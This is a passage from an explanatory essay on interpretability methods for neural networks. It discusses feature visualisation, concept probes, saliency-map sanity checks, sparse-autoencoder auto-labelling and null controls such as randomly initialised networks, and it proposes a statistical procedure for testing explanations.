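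Fel and colleagues themselves caution that a realistic picture is not necessarily a good explanation. Some units may respond to patterns that are rare in photographs, and a method that keeps every picture close to the average photograph could hide those patterns. For example, if a unit responded to faint traces of image compression, an accurate picture might look like noise.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches an image to reference photographs instead of maximising the activation. It records how strongly the features in several layers respond to the photographs, then adjusts the image until its features have a similar distribution of responses. This discourages repetition, because a picture with the same eye repeated 50 times would activate the eye features too often. For a unit inside the network, the references are the patches of photographs that activate it most, and the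 method gives more weight to features that contributed to its activation.

VITAL's pictures are far more recognisable to other networks than MACO's. CLIP identified the right category for 67% of VITAL's pictures for a ResNet-50, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. The ResNet-50 itself gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures but only 29% of MACO's. MACO tries to raise the score for the intended label, but the resulting picture can raise the scores for other labels even more.

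It is harder to say what a VITAL picture reveals about an output. For the "lion" output, the references are randomly chosen photographs of lions, and the basic version of the method matches their features in the layers before the output, without using the output's own weights. If someone swapped the weights of the "lion" and "school bus" outputs, the method would presumably produce the same picture of a lion, although the "lion" output would now respond to buses. The picture shows what the earlier layers register in photographs of lions, which may be useful, but it isn't evidence that the output detects lions. This objection is weaker for units inside the network, because both the choice of patches and the weighting depend on the unit.

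In a study with 58 people, VITAL did better than the other methods on all three tasks. People rated how well a picture matched a category name, and how well a picture for an inner unit matched the patches that most activated it. They also described pictures in their own words, and their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the correct label. The free descriptions are the most convincing result, since nobody had told people what to see. The second task favours VITAL, which builds its pictures to resemble such patches. All three tasks measure whether people can recognise what is in the picture, not whether they can predict the unit's response to a new photograph. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL also did best in a further test using Fel and colleagues' protocol. The most useful comparison would be with the reference photographs themselves. If people can predict a unit's response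 equally well from the patches that went into its picture, the picture may add little to them.

### Pictures as hypotheses

The most plausible defence of feature visualisation is that it suggests ideas for other methods to test. *Don't trust your eyes* recommends using it for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other evidence, such as photographs that activate the unit. Photographs can mislead too, because someone can manipulate a network so that misleading ones rank highest. A low success rate matters less when a picture is only a source of ideas. If one picture in five suggests something true about a unit that nobody had thought of, the only loss from the other four is the time spent ruling them out.

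Visualisations may be especially useful when researchers already believe they know what they have found. For example, researchers train simple classifiers, called concept probes, to detect something such as a horse from a network's internal activity. They often assume that an accurate probe has learned the intended concept. To test this assumption, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained ordinary probes for 148 concepts and collected images that each probe wrongly accepted as containing its concept. They then trained new probes to accept those images, so the new "horse" probe learned from pictures that contained no horses.

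The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the new ones 74%, where chance was 50%. The two kinds of probe also learned similar directions in the network's activity (an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical). A "horse" probe may therefore rely heavily on things that often appear with horses, and its accuracy alone would not reveal this. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use visualisations to look for such errors, since people who choose the concept in advance are likely to assume that the probe has learned it. They also measure whether the probe responds to the part of the image that contains the concept, and whether its answers remain stable when the image changes.

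Suppose the picture for a "horse" probe seems to show a fence. Researchers could compare the probe's responses to fences without horses and to horses without fences, using photographs from the whole range of activations, not only the highest. They could also cover the fence in some photographs and an equal area of grass in others. If the probe responds to fences without horses, and covering fences lowers its response more than covering grass does, the picture has led to a real discovery. If not, the fence may have come from the prior or the viewer.

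## Do explanations of untrained networks look just as convincing?

An analyst can misinterpret what a network learned, as with a "horse" probe that responds to fences. A more basic error is to find a persuasive explanation when the network learned nothing. In signal detection terms, the analyst is the detector, structure learned in training is the signal, and this error is a false alarm. Noise trials are easy to produce by running the same method on a network with random weights.

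### Saliency maps of random networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early use of this control. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the network's score with respect to the image, and this gradient changes when the weights do.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained networks, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a map looks the same whether a network was trained on true or shuffled labels, it can't explain how images relate to their true labels.

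Plain gradient maps and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using a late layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same map after every weight had been randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that uses no network.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the image. People could still make out a bird in the resulting maps after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the positive and negative values were scrambled. The bird remained visible because multiplying by the image carries its shapes into the map. In a picture of a white digit on black, for example, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights, and every map shows the digit's shape.

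A map that stays the same when the network is randomized can still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a digit is usually the only thing in its picture, so even a random network's map may highlight it, and the trained network's map should highlight it too. They therefore designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so the method passed.

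Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that even a map of pure noise scores very well on the randomisation test, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. They also note that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In their tests, guided backpropagation was better than plain gradients at finding the regions that changed the network's output when blurred. The randomisation test can therefore show that a map depends on the weights, but it ranks methods poorly by accuracy.

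### Features with automatic labels

Language models have far too many internal features for people to inspect one by one. At each layer, a transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature for this token. Training keeps the error small while leaving nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept.

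Dictionaries typically contain 16,384 to 262,144 features (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *DECODE*). Researchers therefore ask a language model to read the passages that activate a feature most and write a label, such as "terms from mathematics". A language model then uses the label to predict which other passages activate the feature. Researchers score the label by how successful these predictions are.

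Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores reveal that a network has been trained. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size
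- the same, but with the original embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random vector each time it appeared

They trained autoencoders on several layers of each version and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, wrote a label for each feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage fitted the label. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where random guessing gives 0.5.

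For the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Individual scores varied widely in the trained model, from 0.63 to 0.99 across sixteen randomly chosen features. Examples from the noise control's early layers scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

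One feature in the untrained network responded to the word "papers". Its label described written documents, such as academic papers and court documents, but one of the passages that activated it most was about abrasive papers. Another feature responded to "trainers", and its label mentioned people who train others, although one of its top passages was about sports shoes. In both cases the labelling model attributed a meaning to a feature that responded only to a word, which is closer to pareidolia than anything the untrained network did.

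### Where does the structure come from?

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that text is already sparse, since any passage involves only a few of all possible words and topics, and that random networks preserve this. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are not zero. A random layer that multiplies x by W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an autoencoder can still find it. The other hypothesis is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When Heap and colleagues fed artificial sparse data and unstructured noise to a small random network, the two outputs differed much less in sparsity than the two inputs.

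Extra sparsity alone can't explain the label scores, because a label can predict a feature's activity only if that activity depends on the text. In the noise control, the word "papers" has a different vector each time it appears, so no label could predict a feature's activity. If random networks do add sparsity, it could raise the scores only by making structure already in the text easier to find.

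In the features' defence, the "papers" feature does respond to "papers", and a label limited to that fact would predict its response to new text. The feature becomes a false alarm if the analyst claims that the network learned it. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They say that autoencoders may be accurately describing the simple computation a random network performs, and they do not claim that autoencoders miss what trained networks learn.

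In the same data, the trained and randomised models differed in a way that the average scores don't show. Features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in randomised models still responded to only one or a few. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

Other methods do distinguish trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable patterns in a model's raw activity, without an autoencoder. The average score was 0.80 for a trained Qwen model and 0.61 for the same model with random weights. None of 175 candidate features reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen model, though 11 did in a random Mistral model.

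### Random dictionaries

A high score could also come from the autoencoder's size. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but limited how much parts of the autoencoder could learn. In one version, each direction in the dictionary had to stay close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Its labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. This version also did at least as well as the normal one at causal editing, which tests whether changing the features can make a model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about Paris.

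But this limit leaves room for a lot of learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, while two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions used here typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with completely frozen parts are better controls, and they did worse. Their causal editing scores were 0.57 to 0.63, against about 0.73 for normal training, and when the part that decides which features are active was frozen, only about 30% of labels scored above 0.7. Random parts can do surprisingly well, but they do worse than full training on some tests.

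Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of these features, although all four reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the method's practical value on 113 classification tasks and found that adding autoencoder features to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve performance.

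Features from trained and untrained networks may differ in how reliably they recur across autoencoders, even when the labels for both score well. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Features from a GPT-2 with random weights also received high label scores, but did not recur in this way. A recurring feature can still have the wrong label.

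*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace in a model's activity. A random dictionary, used as a control, revealed the trace as clearly as a trained dictionary did (16.4 standard deviations from the baseline, compared with 15.9 for the trained one), so the paper does not present the trace as evidence about the trained features.

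### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 volumes contain only noise, about 50 will pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

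*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It collects cases in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits (small sets of parts that reproduce a behaviour) all gave plausible explanations of random networks. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy cases. For example, a probe can use a random network's activity to tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, because that activity still carries some information about the words.

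The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is that a random network would do as well. The analyst applies the same method to B random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks whose explanations fit at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Up to one untrained network in 20 could still pass this test at the 5% level, so the paper's claim that no dead salmon can remain after it if the weights are fully random is slightly too strong.

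In the paper's own experiments, probes for the sentiment of reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but they didn't reliably beat probes on 100 random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random versions only at the middle layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but these probes, trained and tested on 1,000 sentences, can't demonstrate it.

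Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions of the network kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison measured what the later layers had added. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

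One could object that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. The paper responds that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. It exempts exploratory work from its criticism, which would include using feature visualisations only as a source of ideas.

### How often is a convincing explanation right?

Even a fairly good analyst can be wrong about most of the explanations they find convincing if real discoveries are rare. Suppose an analyst finds a convincing explanation for 90% of the candidates that reflect learned structure and 30% of those that don't. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 candidates.

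| Candidates that are real | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Convincing and real | Convincing but not real | Convincing explanations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 30% | 450 | 150 | 75% |
| 100 | 90% | 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 30% | 100 | 270 | 27% |
| 100 | 90% | 3% | 90 | 27 | 77% |

When only a tenth of the candidates are real, cutting the false alarm rate to 3% triples the share of detections that are correct, while catching every real candidate barely raises it.

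A second test can also help. A convincing result is three times as likely for a real candidate as for an empty one (90% against 30%), so each independent test that a candidate passes triples the odds that it is real. If the probability starts at 10%, it rises to 25% after one pass, 50% after two and 75% after three. But two language models that read the same passages may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second test adds little evidence.

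Untrained networks can also help to estimate how many candidates are real. If 36% of candidates in a trained network have convincing explanations, compared with 30% in an untrained one, and the hit rate is 90%, the share that are real is

(36 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 10%

This assumes that empty candidates look equally convincing in both networks. Under the formula, Heap and colleagues' overlapping curves could mean either that few of the trained model's features reflect learning or that learned and unlearned features score about equally. The wider variety of tokens in the trained model's later layers favours the second explanation.

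### A procedure for testing explanations

Analysts should write down the claim they are testing before they start, because "this feature responds to 'papers'" and "the network learned the concept of a document" need different evidence.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Run the whole method on null controls | Crediting training with structure that comes from the input, the architecture or the method |
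| Hide which network each explanation came from | Judging an explanation more leniently because a discovery is expected |
| Predict responses to held-out inputs | A label that fits the examples behind it but not new ones |
| Intervene on the unit | Assuming that the network uses information merely because it is present |
| Report both hits and false alarms | Presenting a loose criterion as good detection |

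The right null control depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered, randomising all but the embeddings tests what the later layers added, and replacing the autoencoder's dictionary with a random one tests whether its learned directions mattered. Some controls are too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations and looks inside them for quantities that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a quantity's values destroys its smoothness, so every smooth quantity beats this control. Untrained networks are a harder control because they also compute smooth functions.

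Judges, whether people or language models, should see explanations from trained and untrained networks in random order, without being told which is which. Several judges are better than one, though Kim and colleagues caution that language models may agree because they share biases. Automated judges can also be too harsh. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), people checked 100 explanations that an automated judge had scored zero. Only about 27% were real failures of the model that wrote them, while 43.5% were due to poor reference labels and 11% to mistakes by the judge.

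The held-out test passages should include some that would expose a wrong label. For the "papers" feature, these would be passages about essays that never use the word "papers" and passages about sandpaper that use it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies this idea by rewording sentences and translating them into other languages and scripts, since a feature that responds to a topic should respond to it in any wording or language.

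A label may also fit many features, a problem that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) studies. Testing the label on random passages will rarely reveal this, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds passages that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. It also takes its test passages from separate articles and has two language models from different companies test each other's labels.

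**Intervention.** The analyst changes the unit's activity and checks whether the network's output changes as the explanation predicts. The output should also change more than it does after an equally large change in a random direction. The conclusion can depend on the kind of intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two parts each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. If the analyst switches off one part, the network still works, so the other part seems to be the whole explanation. Forcing either part on while the input is off turns the output on, which shows that both parts matter.

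Null controls measure a method's false-alarm rate. Measuring its hit rate requires cases in which the researchers know what is there, such as Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features or Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs. Both rates should use the same threshold, fixed in advance, and cover every unit tested, not just the ones with the best explanations. A method that finds convincing explanations for 95% of real structures and 90% of empty ones has a d′ of only 0.36.
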